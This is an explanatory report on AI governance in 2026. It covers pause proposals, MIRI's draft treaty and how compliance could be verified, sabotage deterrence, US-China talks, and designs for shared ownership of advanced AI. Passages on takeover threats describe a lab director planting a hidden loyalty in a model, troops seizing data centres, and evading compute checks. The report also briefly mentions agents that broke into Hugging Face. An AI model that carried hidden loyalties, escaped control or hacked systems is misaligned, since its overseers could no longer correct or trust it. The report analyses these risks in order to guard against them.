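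The companies say they want to slow down together. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic proposed a mechanism for developers and governments to do so. But competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products may break antitrust law, which is probably one reason Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. A law that applied to every developer in the country would solve this problem at home, but developers abroad would face no such limit unless their governments agreed to something similar.

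Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but suggested that companies could take the easier course of keeping new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also leave each company with private AI further ahead of what anyone else has, which is close to what a coup plotter would want. A withheld model could also still help to build its successor.

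### Companies that gain from restrictions

Some critics think that Anthropic's warnings mainly benefit Anthropic. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the suspicion that such talk is business strategy. METR has since measured faster progress at Anthropic, which makes it harder to argue that the warnings are pure hype, but warnings about a real danger can still serve a company's commercial interests.

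Freedom Bunker reports a more specific objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that companies with large legal teams will end up writing the rules and will use them to shut out everyone else. He also says that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

The first complaint applies better to some rules than to others. A rich company can bear a large fixed cost, such as an annual audit, more easily than a new one can. A waiting period that covers only frontier models restrains the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. A cap on compute might protect the leaders if it let them keep models that nobody else could legally match.

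The complaint about officials is harder to answer, as the US government's restriction of Anthropic in June showed. Amodei's plan would let an agency extend the waiting period, and if it did so for one company but not its rival, it would be choosing the winner. Congress could limit this power by requiring the agency to apply a published test to every developer, give its reasons and defend each extension in court within days. Congress would then have to write that test, and the people calling for pauses have not yet written one.

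## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

An American limit on AI research would not bind Chinese developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if both countries stopped but others continued, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and his three co-authors, who work at MIRI, therefore propose a draft treaty meant to cover the whole world.

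### Four ways governments might respond

Two of the same researchers, Barnett and Scher, had already compared the treaty route with the alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes four scenarios.

| Scenario | Who would hold power | What would keep AI under control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | A coalition of governments | Joint monitoring, then a worldwide halt that might last decades | Too few governments join, one cheats, or the coalition abuses its powers |
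| US national project | The US government | Central safeguards, tight security and a long lead | Rivals race or attack, the AI escapes control, or officials seize power |
| Light touch | Company executives and boards | Developers' own precautions and better defences | Companies race, spies steal models, and dangerous models spread |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival great powers | Each side's fear that the other will wreck its projects | One side misses a secret project, or an attack leads to war |

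An off switch is the legal and technical machinery for stopping dangerous AI projects everywhere. Building it doesn't commit anyone to a halt, so people who think MIRI exaggerates the danger could still want one for emergencies.

Barnett and Scher rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lock-in. They rate the national project as high-risk for everything except misuse. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favour the halt. Their rating for war looks too low, because they seem to assume that nearly everyone would comply. A coalition that tried to stop a nuclear-armed country from building superintelligence could end up in much the same fight as in the sabotage scenario.

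In late 2026 the world is closest to the light-touch scenario, though the US government's order against Anthropic in June showed how quickly a government can intervene.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
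| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the agreement, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, subject to checks on the chips |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The ban would have covered some models that were already on the market when MIRI wrote it, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for error. They would allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the limit.

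A developer planning a mid-sized training run would have to show inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

The draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Each government would have to punish violations at home. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the research, and interviewing researchers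 and tracking their jobs only monitors the people involved.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would also approve *challenge inspections*, in which a suspicious site is inspected at another party's request. A real treaty would have to prevent a suspect government from vetoing an inspection of itself.

Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could disrupt a project by other means, including disabling its chips. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, while members could normally buy chips from one another, which gives governments a reason to join.

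The terms for lifting the limits are much vaguer than the thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They don't propose a test for any of these. Since either founding member could veto a higher threshold, one government could keep the limits in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

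The arrangement would give two governments a great deal of power over everybody else's computing. Scher and colleagues accept that it could help authoritarians, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but the inspectors' powers would be hard to justify if it turns out to be decades away.

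### Finding the chips

Checking such a treaty would begin with an inventory. Scher and colleagues think governments would have little trouble finding data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, because the buildings are huge and use enormous amounts of electricity. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

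Each government would have to search its own territory for smaller sites, using sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Governments would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites and register them. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. They would need to do the same for chips made by China's own industry, which is growing partly because the United States restricts what China can buy.

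### Checking what a data centre computes

Suppose a company declares that its 20,000 chips only answer customers' questions with an approved model. Inspectors count the chips and check the cables connecting them. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions, so slow connections would make large training runs impractical.

Next, they measure electricity use. If the company declares that its chips are idle half the time but the site draws full power all day, the company has to explain the discrepancy. Finally, they pick some of the declared jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. If 1% of the declared jobs were fake, 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

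Inspectors could do the basic parts of this today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Chips that could reliably report their own activity from a distance are still being researched. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that building ones that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate, so for now inspectors would have to be in the building or make sure the chips were off.

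Armies and intelligence agencies would resist having foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for governments to sign but also gives them an obvious place to cheat.

The draft's biggest weakness a year later is its distinction between training AI and using it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors would mainly have to rule out training. METR has since found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A company could ask an approved model to design its successor, and slow cables wouldn't prevent this. Inspectors would have to tell those requests apart from ordinary programming, and it isn't clear that they could. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and gave it as a reason to stop early.

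### Sites that nobody declared

A government that wanted to cheat would keep some chips off the register. Satellites might spot the heat from a hidden site, or an employee might report it. The size of the site determines how much time there is to find it. The next table uses the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach the ban (10^24 FLOP) | Time for a run 100 times larger |
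|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A site with 1,000 chips, which intelligence services might well miss, could exceed the ban's computation limit in under two weeks. If a dangerous model takes a hundred times that much computation, the same site would need more than three years to train one, and its staff would have to keep the secret throughout. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find violators, but it also bans many models that are probably harmless.

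### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

This safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year and 14 in six years, fewer than the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, the drop to 14 chips would take three years.

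Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Limits on research are therefore essential to MIRI's plan. Without them, the treaty would have to cover ever smaller computers and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. But research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a new training method can fit in an email.

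Governments could instead limit models' abilities directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards, and at the first they would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

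A limit based on perplexity avoids the problem that better algorithms pose for compute limits, since a model trained with little compute gets the same score as an equally good one trained with more. But inspectors can measure perplexity only once training is under way, and they would need test texts that the model had never seen. A model can also become much better at carrying out long tasks without becoming much better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other tests as well, and perplexity would probably work best alongside a limit on compute.

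### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that rival powers can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

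One argument is that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. A threatened government could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the site. Because each side knows this, neither would race to build superintelligence. The idea is appealing because states would not have to trust each other or sign anything.

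Threatening to sabotage a rival's dash to build advanced AI works as a deterrent only if a government can detect the dash and stop it in time, as Barnett and Scher point out. Suppose a dash takes eight months from the first visible sign. A government that needs three months to notice and two months to decide and strike has three months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of the work, the dash takes four months and the strike comes a month too late. Security must also be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for a foreign government to see what is happening and sabotage the project.

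False alarms may be an even bigger problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a country is making a dash. Its rival's spies notice nine out of ten dashes, but they also raise a false alarm in one out of ten years without one. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false. A false alarm under a treaty leads to an unnecessary inspection, but under MAIM it could lead to an unprovoked attack on a nuclear power.

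Governments would also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making clear which projects are destabilising, but these are hard to distinguish from other projects. In November, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about whether the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a foreign spy agency would have far less information than they did.

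MAIM could still fairly describe how governments will behave, whether or not it is a good plan. Barnett and Scher suspect that a stable version would need so much mutual monitoring that it would resemble an off switch. MIRI's draft also relies on force, but as a last resort after inspections, sanctions and a process for settling disputes.

### What arms control teaches

MIRI borrowed most of the draft's parts from older treaties. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a precedent for a numerical limit. A 1987 missile treaty let inspectors monitor factory gates for up to thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray the trucks that came out. The naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of warships, so governments have accepted limits below what they already had.

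These examples show that rivals can agree to inspections, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods might not work for AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those four failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of an AI agreement.

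AI is also physically harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs stays roughly the same. A government can prove that it has cut up a missile but not that it has deleted every copy of a model. Most AI chips also belong to companies that make money with them and don't want a competitor's government looking at their code.

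Biological weapons may be a better comparison for the research ban. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that outlawed them and then ran an enormous secret programme for years. The treaty had no inspections, and the laboratories could pass for ordinary medical research.

AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, while many countries can mine uranium. A government would also have much less to gain by cheating on a treaty if it accepted the argument in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and wouldn't be a weapon anyone could wield. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would be more tempted to cheat than under any previous treaty, because the first to succeed might never face consequences.

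### What Washington and Beijing have announced

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Their talks so far have been about warning each other when something goes wrong.

Talks between the US and China on AI started badly. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to chip restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Later that year, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The release of Mythos revived the talks this spring.

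The US and China discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical texts (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

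The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of talks for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up the alert channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as still in development and the exchange of testing methods as planned.

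In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the first step matters. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Washington couldn't have explained what had happened until 20 July, because OpenAI didn't know before then. The White House Accord does little to fix this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have the accord's monitoring teams and auditors in place by 31 December, but both answer to the companies'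 own directors.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

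China's account is more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of what counts as human involvement, since a commander might approve each strike or only a whole campaign in which machines choose the targets.

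*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Compliance would be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a human order depends on its software, which an army could change in minutes.

After the trip, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, which he had rejected in September. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he didn't say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He was due to meet Xi again within days when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on 3 December. The US and Chinese militaries also held talks in November on crisis communication and on avoiding dangerous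 encounters at sea, but the reports of those talks don't mention AI.

### Chips and alliances

The American restrictions on chips are already in force, and the Commerce Department tightened them days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China built its own chip industry.

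The United States is also organising its partners. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on the AI supply chain. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from hostile actors and to setting up working groups. It puts no limit on AI development. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, did not sign.

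The declaration is less like an arms control treaty than like the Cold War arrangement under which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. It could still help such a treaty, because countries that learn to track chips together to keep them from China could later track them for an inspectorate that included China. But MIRI's draft offers China access to chips in return for accepting inspections, whereas American policy in late 2026 is to withhold the best chips. Nobody in Washington has publicly offered to trade them for a limit on AI.

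## Who should own advanced AI and share its benefits

China and every other country would want something in return for accepting limits on AI. The usual offer is that everyone will share the benefits. That can mean a share of the income from AI, access to the technology or a say in decisions about it, and people can have any one of these without the others.

### A dividend that one person can stop

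In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine an economy so productive that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent health care. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings.

Suppose one company runs that economy. Its founder pays everybody the $40,000 and lets them use the company's AI for free, so income and access are shared widely. Then a small country votes to keep her robots out of its police force, and she stops its citizens' payments. They have no jobs to go back to, and no court can make her pay. Bostrom and colleagues accept in a footnote that a single all-powerful actor could share benefits this way if it were at least slightly generous.

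People can easily lose access to a model that runs on someone else's servers, as users of Claude Fable found in June. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it, but gets no share of the developer's profits and no say over the next model.

A say in decisions is probably the most important of the three, because people can use it to defend the other two. But a vote is worth little if whoever controls the machines can ignore it. It's also worth less if AI becomes persuasive enough to talk voters into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own.

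### Three designs for shared authority

The most centralised of the main proposals is a single multinational laboratory. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) addresses this proposal to the governments attending Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023. Only this laboratory could train models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies could work below that limit, but above a lower threshold they would first have to show that their systems were safe. The laboratory would study how to control powerful AI and build it only once researchers and world leaders had good evidence that they could do so safely.

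Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a consortium of governments modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The consortium would hire one or more private companies to develop AGI. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need its approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times Miotti's limit. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

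In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom says this is close to what already happens. He is neutral on whether there should be one such company or several.

| | Multinational laboratory | Intelsat-style consortium | Worldwide investment |
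|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Not specified | Member states, by equity, with 52% for the US | Shareholders, some with many more votes per share |
| Who can veto | World leaders collectively, by rules not yet written | The US, or any four of the nine founders on major decisions | The company and its host government |
| Who holds the model | The laboratory | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights | The company, perhaps with data centres in several countries |
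| Who can leave | No exit rule; states outside lose access to advanced chips | No exit rule; states that break the training limit lose AI trade | Any shareholder, by selling |

The bottom row does not include people who own no shares and live outside the member states. They would bear the risks of all three designs and could not leave any of them.

### If the laboratory's director tries to take over

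The director of the multinational laboratory could order her staff to give its best model a hidden loyalty to her, and no rival developer would have a comparable model to check it with. Miotti wants an emergency system that detects danger, raises an alarm and halts development, with governments testing it in regular drills. But he describes it mainly as a way to stop companies. It would stop the director only if people outside the laboratory could operate it and tell that something was wrong.

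The laboratory would also set the limit on everyone else's training, so its director would have a say in how far behind the laboratory the rest of the world stayed. Separating the regulator from the laboratory would help, as would inspectors who answer to different member states. The host country is also a danger, because its soldiers could seize the building.

### If the leading state tries to take over

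In Forethought's consortium, the obvious threat is an American president who wants the AI for himself. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whose instructions it should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the president would need five other founders to agree.

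The rule about founders matters because the United States could reach a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies could buy some of the last 23% of the equity, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Forethought's summary includes the rule about founders, but its draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds majority, so the treaty as drafted might not restrain the United States at all.

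A president who means to seize the project may ignore votes. If he sends troops into the American data centres, he gets half of the project's computing power. The other founders can use their kill switches, and the model's weights stay encrypted unless six founders agree to unlock them. These safeguards are much better protection than a promise, but a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and troops might take the machines while it is running. Forethought recommends splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

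If any one founding government could use a kill switch alone, it could threaten to shut down the project unless its demands were met. Bostrom describes a way to prevent this, in which each participating country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the centres run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the centres keep running if five countries withhold theirs but stop if six do. Engineers would have to design the system so that whoever physically controls a data centre can't bypass it.

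The contractor is another weakness in the consortium. Forethought wants the members to forbid making the AI loyal to one person or country, but a private company would train it. The company's chief executive could try the same trick as the laboratory's director, and the members would need their own experts to catch her.

### If a chief executive or host government tries to take over

Under Bostrom's plan, a chief executive who wants power has to overcome both her shareholders and the government, but the shareholders may be a weak check. In Bostrom's example of share classes, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. Someone who owned 1% of the company, all in 1,000-vote shares, would cast 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom wants voting power spread widely and stresses that the numbers are only examples, but founders have used similar arrangements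 to keep control of Meta and Alphabet.

The host government is harder to stop. Bostrom hopes it would hesitate to seize a company whose shareholders include its country's political and business elites. Foreign shareholders could also sue, since the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, including property owned by foreigners.

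But compensation replaces only the income from ownership, not the control. Bostrom gives an example that shows the difference, though he uses it to make a point about treaties. The United States promised the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868 and took them within a decade, after miners had found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. A country that lost its votes in an AI company might also consider money an inadequate replacement.

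Foreign shareholders' influence would also depend on the host government from the start. American law already allows the government to block foreign investments or restrict investors' votes on national security grounds. Bostrom would permit shares of up to perhaps 20% for any one country, including rivals, which would require Washington to roughly reverse its current policy.

Forethought's consortium does best on these tests because its basic design includes physical obstacles to a takeover by its strongest member. Bostrom lists similar obstacles as optional extras, which a company could adopt. His plan has a different advantage, which is that if several companies survive and one is taken over, the others remain to resist the takeover, whereas the laboratory and the consortium would each try to be the only project of its kind.

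### What a fair transition would require

Bostrom and colleagues look for criteria that people with very different politics could accept if superintelligence were on its way, but they don't choose between these designs. Three of the criteria concern who gets what.

*Universal benefit* means that everyone exposed to the risk gets some of the reward. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would die in an AI catastrophe along with everybody else, so fairness requires that she also gain if things go well. *Epsilon-magnanimity* (epsilon is a mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity) means satisfying wishes that would take only a tiny share of a very rich world's resources. If 0.1% of one state's output could end poverty everywhere, whether the state gives 0.1% or nothing matters far more than whether it gives 1% or 10%. *Continuity* means avoiding a sudden reshuffling of wealth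 and power, or their concentration in a few hands.

Other criteria concern safety, quick progress, the welfare of digital minds and the quality of decisions. Bostrom and colleagues want a political system that can either act fast or slow AI down enough for ordinary politics to keep up. They also want the system to be able to adapt its rules, and to impose order if a failure of cooperation would otherwise end in catastrophe.

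These criteria conflict in several places:

- Faster progress brings cures sooner but leaves less time for safety work.
- Somebody able to impose order on the whole world could also rule it, which is the concentration of power that continuity is meant to prevent.
- Continuity protects people from losing what they have, so it also protects very unequal fortunes.
- A binding promise to share is valuable because nobody can change it, but a system that has to adapt needs to be able to change its rules.

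The conflict over order is the hardest, and it appears in most proposals for governing AI. The conflict over unequal fortunes is milder in a very rich world, because poor people could gain a great deal without making anyone else poorer.

Forethought's plan reserves 10% of the consortium's equity for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally among countries and half divided by population. Suppose the consortium makes $10 trillion a year, pays out all its profits, and 190 countries qualify. Each country would get about $2.6 billion from the equal half, and the other half would come to about $60 per person. A country of 10,000 people would receive over $260,000 per person, while India would receive about $62 per person. The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing if her government lost its good standing, although she would bear the same risk.

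### Windfall clauses

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause* in 2020, under which a company promises to give away part of any enormous profits it later makes. The rate rises with profits, much as income tax rates rise with income. A hypothetical schedule shows how this could work for a company that makes $8 trillion in a year.

| Part of annual profit | Share given away | Payment |
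|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 5% | $45 billion |
| $1 trillion to $5 trillion | 20% | $800 billion |
| Above $5 trillion | 50% | $1,500 billion |
| Whole $8 trillion | 29% | $2,345 billion |

Divided among 8.3 billion people, $2,345 billion is about $283 each per year. That would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by about a quarter, and most Americans would hardly notice it. If the company made $200 billion, it would give away $5 billion, or 60 cents per person. To pay everyone $40,000, it would need profits of over $660 trillion, several times what the whole world now produces. Whether everyone could receive a comfortable income therefore depends much more on how large the economy becomes than on the exact rates.

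A company could also avoid much of the payment. If it split into two equal companies, each making $4 trillion, they would give away $1.29 trillion between them, and the dividend would fall to about $155. It could instead shift profits to a chip supplier that hadn't signed, so an effective clause would have to treat connected companies as one. And if many developers competed fiercely, there might be no windfall to share. People with money to spend would then benefit through lower prices.

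### Public funds, taxes and dividends

A *public wealth fund* owns shares on the public's behalf. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in one since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A fund that owned 10% of the company in the example and received a tenth of its $8 trillion profit would collect $800 billion. That comes to about $2,350 for each American or $96 for each person in the world. Nearly all public wealth funds so far have served the people of a single country or state.

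Unlike a windfall clause, a fund can also have votes in the company. Those votes give citizens a say if the fund answers to them, but give the president one more way to control the company if it answers to him.

A government can tax AI profits without any promise from the company, but most of the revenue goes to the country where the company is based. Bostrom accepts that this gives other countries a reason to prefer an Intelsat-style consortium, where their share of the profits could escape American tax. A tax on compute is harder to avoid by shifting profits, because officials can count chips. A tax of 50 cents per chip per hour on 20 million chips running all year would raise about $88 billion, or $11 per person worldwide. But a hospital would pay as much per chip as a developer of superintelligence, and data centres might move to countries without the tax.

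Each of these methods could pay for a *direct dividend*, an equal payment to every person. A dividend is simple and leaves people free to decide what they need, but it requires a rule about who counts as a person. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if digital minds could vote, someone could win elections by copying them. They suggest that a mind and its copy might have to split one vote. If digital minds also received the dividend, it would need a similar rule to prevent anyone from collecting more money by copying them.

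### What governments and developers offered in 2026

AI developers have been more willing to propose sharing the income from AI than sharing control over it. In April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. In October 2025 Anthropic had already listed national funds holding AI shares, and taxes on AI use, as ideas worth studying. Neither proposal would give people in other countries a vote on what the companies build.

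Anthropic's stock market listing brings it closer to Bostrom's model because many more people can now buy a share of its profits. However, its trust keeps them from buying much control.

Governments have offered less. The United States is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts hold funds of American shares, so the children will own tiny stakes in AI companies, though Congress didn't design the accounts with AI in mind. The White House Accord and the San Francisco Declaration weren't about sharing AI's benefits. No major government has offered the rest of the world a fixed share of AI income or a vote on what its AI developers build.

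### Slow decisions and weaker incentives

Joint projects have a reputation for being slow. Intelsat is a partial exception, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In August 1962, the United States passed the law that started the process. It signed an agreement with its partners two years later, the first satellite launched in 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The project moved quickly because the Americans negotiated with a small group, wanted a success in the space race, and left the hardest questions for later.

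Two years could still be too long in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom compares an intelligence explosion to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment because nobody can write regulations fast enough. He thinks a company under close government supervision would manage this better than a new international body. The objection is stronger for launching a model than for stopping one, because a consortium could require broad agreement before it deploys anything and still let a few members order a short halt.

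Sharing profits might also discourage investment, but a windfall clause like the one above would hardly affect a company's ordinary plans because it takes nothing from the first $100 billion. Somewhat weaker incentives may even be desirable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AGI. Once the market passes a certain size, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidation, binding commitments and cautious public projects can improve the outcome in some versions of the model.

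More worryingly, a joint project might speed AI up. Forethought wants the consortium to do training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get so far ahead that it could slow down later without being overtaken. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. This is a gamble that the members would use their lead to slow down, and people who want a pause now have good reason to reject it.

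### Poorer states

The Americans decided within a month of the 1962 Communications Satellite Act to keep developing countries out of the Intelsat negotiations, partly because those countries were likely to want one vote per nation. Forethought's plan would also exclude developing countries from the founding group, which would consist of nine rich countries. Forethought calls this unjust to most of the world's population but perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control.

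Bostrom defends this by arguing that the realistic alternatives are worse. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient for AI ownership would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it.

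The comparison is fair, but a score of 0.9 still means extreme inequality. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, though the poorest governments have the least to spend. A LessWrong commenter objected that his plan would hand a fortune to founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, had made catastrophe more likely. Another replied that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily without abandoning the plan.

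Forethought's proposal to give poorer states free shares would spare them the cost of buying in, but it would still leave them without a say. A better version would guarantee them some votes on decisions that could kill their citizens, even if they had none on budgets and contracts.

### Promises made before anyone has won

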